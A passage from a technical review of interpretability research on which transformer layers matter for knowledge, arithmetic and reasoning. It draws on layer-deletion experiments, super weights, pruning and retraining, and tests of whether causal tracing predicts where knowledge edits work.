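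Their best evidence is an experiment with two Llama-style models of 130 million weights, which differed only in where they normalise. One used Pre-LN, and the other used Post-LN, an older design that normalises the stream itself after each addition. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first made little difference to accuracy on school science questions. In the Post-LN model, removing deep layers did more damage than removing early ones. BERT-Large, a public Post-LN model, showed the same pattern on a reading test.

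An early deletion affects more layers in both designs, so the number of later layers can't be the whole explanation. The size explanation can account for the reversal, because each normalisation in a Post-LN model shrinks everything already in the stream. If each new contribution is as long as the stream and points in an unrelated direction, older contributions shrink by a factor of √2 each time. After ten additions, an early contribution has 1/32 of its original length, and the most recent ones dominate. The experiment is also evidence against the idea that language models must keep their essential content in early layers, although the change of design may also have changed where that content is stored.

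Sun, Song and colleagues multiplied the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ during training to weaken the effect in Pre-LN models. In the small model, this kept the variance at the last layer to about 25, compared with up to 175 without the change. The damage from removing single layers became more even across layers, and removing deep layers did more harm than before. In *SiameseNorm* (2026), another design that keeps the size of the stream stable, removing single layers also raised the loss more than in a Pre-LN model.

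However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the 1/√ℓ scaling and found no clear improvement in the use of deep layers on three measures. Models that gained layers during training did make more use of their deep layers. The size of the stream seems to matter, but so does the way a model is trained.

### Preparing the tokens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting the first layer did serious damage, while deleting any other single layer hardly affected the model's predictions. Neither cascades nor size would lead one to expect such a sudden jump in damage at the first layer. Earlier research had found the first layer exceptionally important in ResNets, a type of image network, so the effect does not seem specific to language or to stored facts.

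Lad and colleagues propose that a language model works in four overlapping stages:

- In detokenization, the first layers join tokens into words and names.
- In feature engineering, the following layers build up information about meaning.
- In prediction ensembling, from about the halfway point, many components together turn this information into likely next words.
- In residual sharpening, the last layers remove unsuitable candidates and adjust the model's confidence.

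Researchers deleted each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without its first layer, a model spread its probability thinly over many words. Swapping the first two layers did similar damage, even though every weight was still in the model. Among the middle layers, both changes did little damage, and swaps did less than deletions. We would expect this pattern if early layers prepare tokens for later ones. The first layer normally processes raw tokens, which it can't do if it runs second, and the layer that now runs first receives vectors it never received in training.

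Early attention sublayers concentrate more on the previous five tokens than later ones do, which is also consistent with the idea that they assemble tokens into words. In Pythia-2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of a long word to its last token.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, degraded one sublayer at a time in the 12-layer version of GPT-2 by storing its weights with only 2 bits each. Salfati measured the damage as the KL divergence between the normal and altered next-word probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical. In layer 0, the divergence was 4.7 after degrading attention and 1.1 after degrading the feed-forward sublayer. In layers 5 to 9, it never exceeded 0.3 for either type. If early layers mattered mainly because their feed-forward sublayers store facts, we would not expect degrading attention to do so much more damage.

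Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compare middle layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes. They ran the middle layers of Llama-2-7B in several unusual ways, without any retraining. The changes, from most to least harmful, were:

1. replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer;
2. skipping them;
3. running them side by side on the same input and averaging the results;
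4. running them in reverse order;
5. running them in random order, or side by side three times over.

Middle layers can evidently use each other's output in almost any order, so they seem to share a common format. They also do different work, since replacing them with copies of one layer did more harm than removing them. A middle layer may therefore contribute something that no other layer does, even if the model performs well without it. Changes to these layers generally did little harm, but scores on GSM8K collapsed when the layers ran in parallel.

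The first and last few layers use different formats from the middle layers. In the 40-layer Llama-2-13B, the vectors fell into four groups by similarity: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the long middle stretch, and the last layer or two. Deleting an early layer can therefore leave the middle layers with vectors in a format they cannot use. The boundaries between groups differ from model to model, and the middle layers' tolerance for changes may differ too. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) trained models on logic questions and then replaced one layer's output with another's. The middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma were not interchangeable.

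### One weight in an early layer

Zeroing a single weight can do about as much damage as removing a whole cornerstone sublayer. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed one weight in the feed-forward down matrix of layer 2 of Llama-7B. For comparison, they kept that weight and zeroed 7,000 of the largest other weights. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

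| | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| One super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 1,211 |

The super weight multiplies an input that is already large, which produces one enormous number in the residual stream. That number stays there through the rest of the model, whatever the prompt. Without the super weight, Llama-7B becomes much more likely to predict common words and punctuation. For "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9 percent. When Yu and colleagues restored the enormous number but left the weight at zero, they recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in some other way.

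The super weight is a single number, so it cannot hold the knowledge behind seven different tests. It is an unusually clear case of a component without which the model cannot use knowledge it stores elsewhere. It could also explain why an early feed-forward sublayer can be a cornerstone, but Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, who published two months before Yu and colleagues, did not look for such weights.

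Super weights are usually in early layers. Yu and colleagues list one each in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both in layer 1, and four in OLMo-7B, in layers 1, 2, 7 and 24. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the jump in perplexity in five models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, yet accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The paper found no measurable effect in five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. For those models, however, the researchers zeroed the largest weights instead of looking for sudden spikes in the stream, as Yu and colleagues had done, so they may have missed some super weights.

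### Whether harder problems use more depth

If deep layers did the reasoning, as Gromov and colleagues suggest, harder problems should make more use of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = Σ ℓ · e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

Here e(ℓ) measures how much skipping layer ℓ affects the processing of later tokens. In a three-layer model, importances of 5, 3 and 2 give a score of 1.7, while importances of 2, 3 and 5 give 2.3.

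They applied the score to mathematics problems at several levels of difficulty and to questions that require chaining several facts together, with 20 examples at each level. The score stayed flat in both cases. They also compared two Qwen-2.5 models of different depths by training linear maps to predict the larger model's vectors from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same work over more layers.

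This weakens the idea that deep layers are reserved for difficult reasoning, but it does not rule out that they reason. The score counts only effects on later tokens, and the deep layers of these models mostly affect the current token. A layer that computed the next digit of a sum could matter a great deal and hardly raise the score. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained only on mathematics used more layers for later steps in a calculation, so a fixed depth is not inevitable.

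### Layers that are nearly linear

Another way to compare layers is to ask how complicated their work is. Salfati recorded what each layer of Mistral-7B adds to the stream and tried to predict it from the layer's input with a single matrix. The fit has the measure

R² = 1 − ‖actual contribution − predicted contribution‖² / ‖actual contribution‖²

A value of 1 means that one matrix could do all the layer's work.

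| Layer of Mistral-7B | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 31 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

Salfati infers that early layers build new features while deep layers make simple adjustments. Replacing the last layer, which has 218 million weights, with a linear map of 6.3 million weights raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151. Although each linear map closely copied the layer it replaced, it altered the inputs of the layers after it, so the linear maps for those layers no longer fitted well.

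The trend does not hold for every model. In GPT-2, R² was about 0.95 at all depths. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) examined only GPT-2's feed-forward sublayers and found values of 0.996 in layer 2, 0.22 in layer 8, and 0.71 in the last layer. It concludes that layers do not universally become more linear with depth. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), the middle feed-forward sublayers were the easiest to replace with linear maps.

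Even in Mistral-7B, the trend could be explained in two ways. The low values near the input could reflect fact retrieval, because looking up a fact by matching keys is not a linear operation. They could equally reflect the joining of tokens into words.

### The last layer and the early layers of Qwen

The cascade explanation fails most clearly at the last layer. It predicts that deleting this layer should do the least harm, because there are no later layers to disturb. But Gromov and colleagues had to keep it, and Lad and colleagues found that removing it broke their models. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, though GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. In Salfati's experiment on GPT-2, damage was high at the start, low in the middle, and higher again in layer 11, the last.

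The size explanation fits the last few layers better, because they add relatively large vectors. Their importance may also be linked to super weights. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces enormous numbers like the one in Llama-7B through several models. One or two early layers add them to the stream, and one or a few layers near the end cancel them by adding numbers of about the same size with the opposite sign. Deleting one of these late layers could leave an enormous number in the stream when the model converts the stream into probabilities.

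Some early layers of Qwen models may be exceptions. Gromov and colleagues found blocks near the input that hardly change the stream's direction, so the size explanation predicts that deleting them would do little harm. But Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B stopped writing coherent text without certain very early layers, so not every early layer can be an exception. The position of the sensitive layers may depend on the model. In Qwen3-4B, for example, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the enormous numbers in the first token's vector to one layer. Before that layer, that token's vector is no larger than the other tokens' vectors.

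### A control for position

To separate content from position, researchers could compare each deletion with a disturbance of the same size at the same depth. In one run, they would delete the layer. In another, they would keep it and add a random vector as long as the layer's contribution. Both runs push the stream off course by the same distance, but only the deletion removes what the layer contributes. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

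| Fact recall lost, in points | Early layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| After deletion | 40 | 10 |
| After a random disturbance of the same size | 36 | 2 |
| Difference | 4 | 8 |

Here the early deletion does four times as much damage, yet the deep layer's own contribution matters twice as much for recall.

Random vectors may harm a model's performance less than the loss of meaningful ones does, which would inflate the difference at every depth. Researchers would so need to repeat the comparison on a task that supplies the facts in the prompt. If the difference is large for fact recall and small for that task, the layer probably contributes something specific to recall, either a stored fact or a way to retrieve one.

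None of these teams matched disturbances across depths in this way. Csordás and colleagues came closest. In one version of their experiment, they subtracted a layer's contribution from the input of each later layer without letting the resulting errors spread. They used this version to find pairs of layers where the later one builds directly on the earlier one, and did not use it to measure which abilities the model loses.

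## Whether the pattern survives a change of test

Researchers can also make the same deletion and change only the test. If removing a layer destroys a fact, the model should fail to give that fact however its answers are scored. Song and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36 according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). They removed one layer at a time and scored the models' MMLU answers in three ways.

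### The same questions under three scoring methods

Two of the methods use likelihood scoring. One compares the probabilities of the answer options, and the other uses the probability of each answer as a continuation of the text. The third method uses generation scoring. Under likelihood scoring, accuracy in both models fell mainly when Song and colleagues removed one of the earliest layers. Under generation scoring, it also fell substantially when they removed middle or deep layers.

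A model that still gives the right option the highest probability has kept what it needs to choose that option, so at least part of the drop under generation scoring must come from something other than lost facts. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker multi-step reasoning and weaker coherence over long stretches of text. The answer format could also be a cause.

### Where the right option takes the lead

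Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, offer an explanation for why likelihood scores depend so little on deep layers. After each layer, they converted the model's current vector into scores for the answer options, using the same conversion that the model applies after its last layer. They then calculated how far the right option was ahead:

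margin(ℓ) = average of (score of the right option − highest score of any wrong option)

The margin was negative in the early layers and turned positive quite suddenly, at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. In roughly the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B, the same option scored highest for almost every question.

Once the right option scores highest, the later layers only have to keep it there. When Shi and colleagues removed some of these later layers, its margin over the other options shrank but stayed positive. When they also removed earlier ones, the right option never took the lead. The later the margin turned positive, the smaller the share of layers they could remove before accuracy collapsed (correlation −0.96). This explanation fits likelihood scores well, because they depend only on the order of the options. In generation, the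 right answer also has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, and deep layers could help with that without changing the order of the options.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that MMLU scores collapse because knowledge is lost, as Gromov and colleagues proposed. Shi and colleagues examined a version of Llama-3-8B that could no longer answer the questions after half its layers were removed. At its last layer, the average vector most resembled that of layer 24 in the intact model, but the vector used to select an option resembled that of layer 9. They infer that the model retained the knowledge but did not form a decision. However, a general resemblance between vectors does not show that particular facts survived. The early layers may also encode the right option in a form that the final conversion decodes incorrectly, in which case the answer is determined earlier than the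 margin suggests.

### Mathematics, common sense and retrieval

Song and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, using likelihood scoring. Together with their GSM8K results, this lets us compare both subjects under both kinds of scoring.

| | Likelihood scoring | Generation scoring |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU: harm mainly from removing the earliest layers | MMLU: harm from removing middle and deep layers too |
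| Mathematics | MathQA: at most 6 to 8 points lost, from early and middle layers | GSM8K: sharp drops from removing middle and deep layers |

The two columns differ more than the two rows, which is not what we would expect if the deep layers served reasoning and not knowledge. Deep layers mattered when the model had to write, whether the subject was mathematics or general knowledge. The MathQA result is the weakest evidence of the four, because a model that does only a little better than guessing cannot lose many points.

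On HellaSwag, also with likelihood scoring, removing an early layer lowered the score by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or deep layer barely changed it.

The largest drops came in key-value retrieval, where the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model has to find the value for a given key. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any other layer had almost no effect. Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in the early layers. But the task requires no stored knowledge, because the answer is in the prompt, so removing an early layer probably damages something more basic, such as the preparation of tokens for later layers. In the older LLaMA-7B, removing layer 8 or layer 10 also lowered accuracy noticeably, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

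Their experiment with science questions suggests that later layers do contribute to recall. Removing middle and deep layers harmed Llama-3.1-8B less when the prompt included evidence. If only the early layers held facts, supplying the facts should not reduce the harm from losing a later layer.

### Which layers GSM8K depends on

Song and colleagues write in their summary that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, but their GSM8K results are more mixed. In Qwen3-8B, the largest drops exceeded 50 points, and layers 6, 23 and 35 stood out whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. Counting from 0, layer 6 is about a sixth of the way through the model, layer 23 is about two-thirds of the way, and layer 35 is the last.

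Song and colleagues then removed the 32 attention heads of layer 35 one at a time. Removing certain heads lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing most of the others lowered it little or not at all. In this model, each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values, and removing heads from the same group had similar effects. They call the heads whose removal lowered the score sharply "reasoning heads".

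The last layer is an odd place for reasoning, because its output goes straight into the choice of the next token and no later layer can use it. These heads may be necessary for writing of any kind, and Gromov and colleagues had to keep the last layer in all their models. Removing the heads and asking the model to copy or summarise a text would help to settle this.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit the summary even less well. When Song and colleagues prompted the model to reason step by step, the early and middle layers were the most sensitive, with drops of 60 points or more, and the deeper layers mattered less. A version trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. In another run on the same benchmark, with eight worked examples in the prompt, they instead describe the middle and deep layers as the most sensitive.

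A gentler experiment also suggests that the deepest layers matter less. Song and colleagues replaced the attention output matrix in the DeepSeek-trained version with the original Llama's, one layer at a time. Every layer still worked, so the later ones did not have to run with a part missing. The largest losses, about 6 points, came from early and middle layers. This shows where the extra training improved the model, which may not be where the original model reasons.

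### Why two studies of the same benchmarks disagree

Gromov and colleagues found almost the opposite on two of these tests. As they deleted layers, their model's MMLU scores stayed roughly steady at first, even when it wrote out its steps, while its HellaSwag scores fell from the first deletions. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Gromov and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
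| Model | Llama-2-70B (80 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), Qwen3-8B (36 layers) |
| Layers removed | Growing blocks, chosen to do little harm | Each layer in turn |
| Healing | Yes | No |
| MMLU with written answers | Robust at first | Middle and deep layers matter |
| HellaSwag | Falls with any pruning | Only early layers matter much |
| HellaSwag classed as | Reasoning | Knowledge |

Both MMLU results could be right. Gromov and colleagues deleted the blocks that changed the residual stream least, so they may never have removed the layers that written answers depend on most. Song and colleagues removed every layer in turn. Healing could also restore a pruned model's ability to write a readable answer. Model size matters too, since one layer is about 1 percent of Llama-2-70B's depth and 3 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's.

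The HellaSwag results may differ because small losses add up. If each deep layer contributed half a point, Song and colleagues would see an almost flat line when they removed one layer at a time. Removing 20 such layers together would lower the score by about 10 points if the losses were additive, and Gromov and colleagues would see a steady decline.

The labels make the two studies look more consistent than they are. Each team labels HellaSwag in a way that makes its result seem to support the view that early layers hold knowledge and deep layers reason. If the teams swapped labels, both results would count against that view. Song and colleagues also discuss MathQA among the knowledge tasks and GSM8K among the reasoning tasks, though both consist of math problems.

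### How small errors add up

Tests also differ in how many steps they require, and mistakes compound. If mistakes are independent, a drop in per-step accuracy from 95 to 80 percent lowers the share of eight-step problems solved from 66 to 17 percent.

The effect is much stronger on long problems. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned Qwen3-8B with the method of Men and colleagues. The model's MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME, where solutions run to thousands of tokens, was close to zero once they had removed a tenth of the layers. Suppose a solution takes 500 steps and a deletion lowers the accuracy of each step from 99.9 to 99.5 percent. The chance of solving the problem then falls from 61 to 8 percent, while the score on a test with one step per question falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

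How concentrated reasoning appears to be in particular layers seems to depend partly on the length of the problems. Wang, Lyu and colleagues removed each layer in turn from s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to reason at length, and tested it on AIME. Almost every layer mattered, and they conclude that reasoning depends on contributions from the whole model. Nepal and colleagues, who used shorter problems, had found one critical layer in Qwen-2.5-7B.

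Gromov and colleagues point out that pruning errors did not build up in this way when their model wrote out its steps on MMLU. A wrong remark before a multiple-choice answer may not change the final choice, whereas a wrong number in a GSM8K solution usually carries through to the end.

Compounding also can't explain why two kinds of damage that lower the score on one test equally have very different effects on another. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports such a case in Falcon-H1, a model that combines attention with state-space components, which keep a running summary of the text. The intact model scored 56.8 percent on MMLU.

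| Removed from the middle third of the layers | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| All state-space components | 45.4% | 28.0% |
| All attention components | 44.1% | 0.0% |

The two deletions lowered MMLU scores by nearly the same amount, but only the loss of attention completely destroyed GSM8K performance. The middle attention components must contribute something that GSM8K requires and MMLU mostly does not. That could be reasoning or something simpler, such as carrying the numbers in a problem to where the model calculates with them.

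Long answers can also fail because the model gets stuck repeating itself. Wang, Lyu and colleagues counted a solution as looping if it repeated some sequence of 30 words or tokens at least ten times. Removing one layer from Qwen3-8B raised the share of looping solutions from 10 percent to 40 percent, and removing two raised it to 100 percent. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the loops, but accuracy with two or three layers removed stayed well below the original, so looping was evidently not the only problem.

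### Sums with a one-token answer

Shrestha and colleagues used short sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. They scored only the first token and compared only the ten digits, so neither answer length nor format could affect the score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layers that mattered most for these sums were broadly the ones that mattered on GSM8K. Removing them therefore damages arithmetic itself, not only the ability to write a long solution.

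Sample solutions from damaged models fit this result. One problem from Nepal and colleagues asks how long Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen-2.5-7B correctly worked out that she reads 0.4 pages per minute, but then divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama-3.1-8B gave 20/8 as 4 and later 480/60 as 96. In an example from Shrestha and colleagues, a pruned model multiplied 32 chickens by 6 eggs and got 364. All three models chose suitable operations in a sensible order but got the calculations wrong. These are a few selected examples, so they can't show how common this pattern is.

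The one-token test is hard because the model has to do two operations without writing down the result of the first. The intact Llama model scored only about 60 percent. Minitron, the public model with half of Llama's layers, scored 13 percent, where picking a digit at random would score 10. Yet after further fine-tuning it solved 23.9 percent of GSM8K problems, which would be impossible for a model that could not add at all. Minitron may have too few layers to do two operations in one pass, but in a written solution it can do them one at a time.

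Similar failures occur in code. In one sample, a pruned model wrote a sensible program but opened an index with a square bracket and closed it with a round one, so the program could not run. Removing layer 23 from Qwen made such errors much more frequent. Deleting some layers of Mistral-7B led to badly labelled code blocks, which can make a marking script reject a working program. The score alone is not enough to distinguish this formatting failure from a failure to reason.

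Shrestha and colleagues also found that repetitive text and wrong answers do not always occur together. With layer 24 removed, Mistral-7B kept generating repetitive text after giving a valid answer, but its scores did not drop.

### What retraining restores

After full fine-tuning on GSM8K problems, the pruned Llama and Qwen models still scored 28 and 24 points below the intact ones. Qwen fell short even though Shrestha and colleagues had removed seven of its layers one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least hurt performance on GSM8K training problems.

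The remaining layers can score higher than this. Mistral-7B with eight layers removed reached only 11.3 percent after full fine-tuning, but a version with seven removed reached 28.5 percent after broader training followed by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Minitron's makers also reported better performance after further stages of training, which the public version had not gone through. The size of the remaining gap therefore depends heavily on the training.

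Shrestha and colleagues also removed about a quarter of the layers from the deep end of two models, then trained the pruned models on the intact models' answers to general instructions. The table shows what share of their original performance the retrained models kept.

| | GSM8K | Programming (HumanEval+) | News summaries (XSUM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 layers removed | 63% | 56% | 3% |
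| Qwen-2.5-7B, 7 layers removed | 15% | 14% | 60% |

No single rule about what deep layers do can cover both Qwen and Llama. The Qwen row looks like strong evidence that deep layers are used for reasoning, but in Llama the same procedure preserved most of the arithmetic and ruined the summaries. Summarising a news report requires little stored knowledge and no long calculation, so neither lost knowledge nor lost reasoning explains the Llama result. Llama may have lost some control over its writing, such as when to stop.

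### Whether "reasoning layer" is the right name

Layers 15 and 18 are the critical ones in Llama-3.1-8B, and research on arithmetic in the Llama-3 models gives a more precise idea of what they contribute. To answer a sum, the model has to bring the numbers to the last token, where it forms its answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that the numbers reach the last token at layers 15 and 16 in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

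*All for One* (2025) tested whether these layers are necessary for mental arithmetic by preventing the last token from attending to the rest of the sum in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop in accuracy on every task, and blocking layer 16 affected all but two. Removing nearly 60 of the 64 heads in these two layers still preserved 95 percent accuracy, so few of the heads are necessary.

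Layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B seems to do part of the adding. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 addition neurons among the 14,336 in that layer's feed-forward sublayer. With the sublayer's other neurons set to zero, the model still got 86 percent of additions right, compared with 95 percent when intact. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for calculations with months, weekdays and hours were among the same 28. This agrees with Nepal and colleagues' finding that the layer's feed-forward sublayer matters much more than its attention.

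*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also found that different tasks share arithmetic neurons. It identified neurons in late feed-forward sublayers that contribute to arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code. It then set all other neurons in these sublayers to their average output, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact. With about 100 to 500 shared neurons kept per layer, the model did nearly as well as the intact one on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more neurons.

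"Reasoning layer" is therefore a misleading name for layers 15 and 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that layer 15 helps to bring the numbers together and layer 18 helps to add them. Without either layer, the model would fail a test made of sums even if it could still work out which sums to do, but its answers to most trivia questions would change little. Nepal and colleagues took this contrast as a sign of specialised reasoning layers.

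Layer 23 in Qwen-2.5-7B is a less clear case, because removing it harms both arithmetic and bracket matching. Both tasks require exact handling of symbols, which many kinds of reasoning also need. Researchers could test whether the layer matters for reasoning more broadly by letting the damaged model use a calculator for every calculation, and by giving it logic puzzles without numbers. If it then did as well as the intact model, the layer would matter for calculation but not for planning a solution. If it still failed, calling it a reasoning layer would be easier to defend.

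## Whether the located layers are the right ones to edit or compress

Researchers have tested two predictions about located layers, and the results are mostly discouraging. The first is that the best layer to edit when correcting a fact is the one where an experiment located it. The second is that engineers can make a model smaller by protecting the important layers and compressing the rest.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

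ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, rewrites a single feed-forward sublayer. They chose the layer by causal tracing, which restores parts of a corrupted prompt's processing to see what brings the answer back, and they averaged the results over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing also predicts success for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly, and edited each one at nine different layers. For every fact and layer they calculated two numbers:

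tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(corrupted)) / (p(clean) − p(corrupted))

edit success = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

In the first formula, p is the probability of the true answer, and the researchers restored five neighbouring feed-forward sublayers at a time. In the second, p is the probability of the false answer the edit is meant to insert. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95.

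At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, although it should be positive if editing works best where the model stores the fact. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent. For many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 changed them.

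ROME's high success rate may have left little for tracing to predict. Its average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that one layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Success varied more within layers in these experiments, but tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points of additional variation. One of the largest gains came when they trained the model to give the true answer to a corrupted prompt, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

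### A wrong trace or a different question

The result could mean that tracing points to the wrong layer, or that tracing correctly shows where a fact is but editing depends on something else.

Hase and colleagues prefer the explanation that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose layer 16 adds 6 to the score of "Paris" whenever a prompt is about the Eiffel Tower. A researcher edits layer 6 so that, for the same prompts, it leads the model to add 10 to the score of "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although layer 16 still adds 6 to the score of "Paris".

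*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris under several wordings. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a sentence about the city's most iconic structure. For the Space Needle, a change of wording moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. This is some evidence that the peak does not mark where a fact is stored, because rephrasing the question should not move a stored fact. But these are only a few examples, and a model could hold several copies of a fact that different wordings reach.

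Further training can also shift the peak. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 facts per model and found that the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. The tuning seems unlikely to have moved the facts themselves by six layers.

Tracing is better at identifying which token to edit than which layer. It singles out the last token of the subject, and Hase and colleagues note that ROME works better there than at other tokens. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, confirmed this in a model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to early and middle feed-forward sublayers at the subject's last token. Edits worked best at that token and much worse at tokens after the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them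 exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by testing edits at different layers.

### One good layer for every fact

If the best layer for an edit depended on where the model stores each fact, no single layer should work well for all facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this by editing each fact at every layer and comparing the best layer for each fact with the best fixed layer for a set of facts. The table also includes results for a fixed layer chosen by causal tracing. WikiBio consists of longer biographical texts.

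| Edits that took effect, in percent | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Fixed layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 100 | 98.7 | 94.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 89.0 | 82.6 | 68.9 |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 93.0 | 85.4 | 68.2 |

WikiBio was the hardest case. In most other combinations of model and test, the best fixed layer came within about two points of the ideal. Good layers were largely the same for different sets of facts but differed between models. Editability therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the fact, which fits the idea of overriding. This pattern could also mean that a model stores most of its facts at the same depth, but then tracing should have found that depth more reliably.

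Datta and colleagues propose a way to find a good layer with less computation. For each layer, they calculate two gradients, which show how small changes to its weights would affect the old answer and the new one, and multiply them. The product is large where both answers depend on the same weights in the same way. Layers chosen this way gave better edits than traced layers in most tests, though on GPT-2 XL the average gain in the overall score was only about 2 percent. Traced layers still gave better edits than random ones, so tracing does provide some information about where to edit.

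Engineers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula and the verbal description of a rule separately, then edits a different range of layers for each. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edits a Gemma3 model and reports that 95.2 percent of edits succeeded at the traced layers, compared with 94.8 percent at the last three layers. The gap was wider on one measure of how well edits generalised, 75.0 against 70.9. Tracing seems a reasonable first guess, but it is better to try several layers when possible.

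### Why a successful edit proves little

Researchers have also often argued the reverse, that if editing a component changes a behaviour, the component must be responsible for it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) built a case where this argument fails. They tried to make the answers of Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. An earlier method had picked out the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones.

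With that method's own edits, the 16 chosen heads worked far better than random sets of 16. But the method used the same measurements to choose the heads and to edit them, which favoured the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best possible edit to any given set of heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training that could adjust every head. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked equally well on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

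The result concerns truthfulness and attention heads, so it does not transfer directly to ROME, which edits single facts in feed-forward sublayers. It still weakens one argument for the view that those sublayers store facts. Meng and colleagues made GPT-2 XL give new answers by rewriting one such sublayer, but this alone does not show that the old answers were stored there.

### Rank reduction that improves a model

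Compression is a different test from editing because it damages a layer without trying to insert anything. LASER, the rank-reduction method of Sharma and colleagues, uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pieces σuvᵀ ordered by size. Each piece takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ, and writes the result along a direction u. The v directions are all perpendicular to each other, as are the u directions. Keeping the r strongest pieces gives the closest possible approximation of rank r. LASER tries this on one matrix at a time, varying the layer and r. Sharma and colleagues picked the best combination using a fifth of each test's questions and measured accuracy on the rest.

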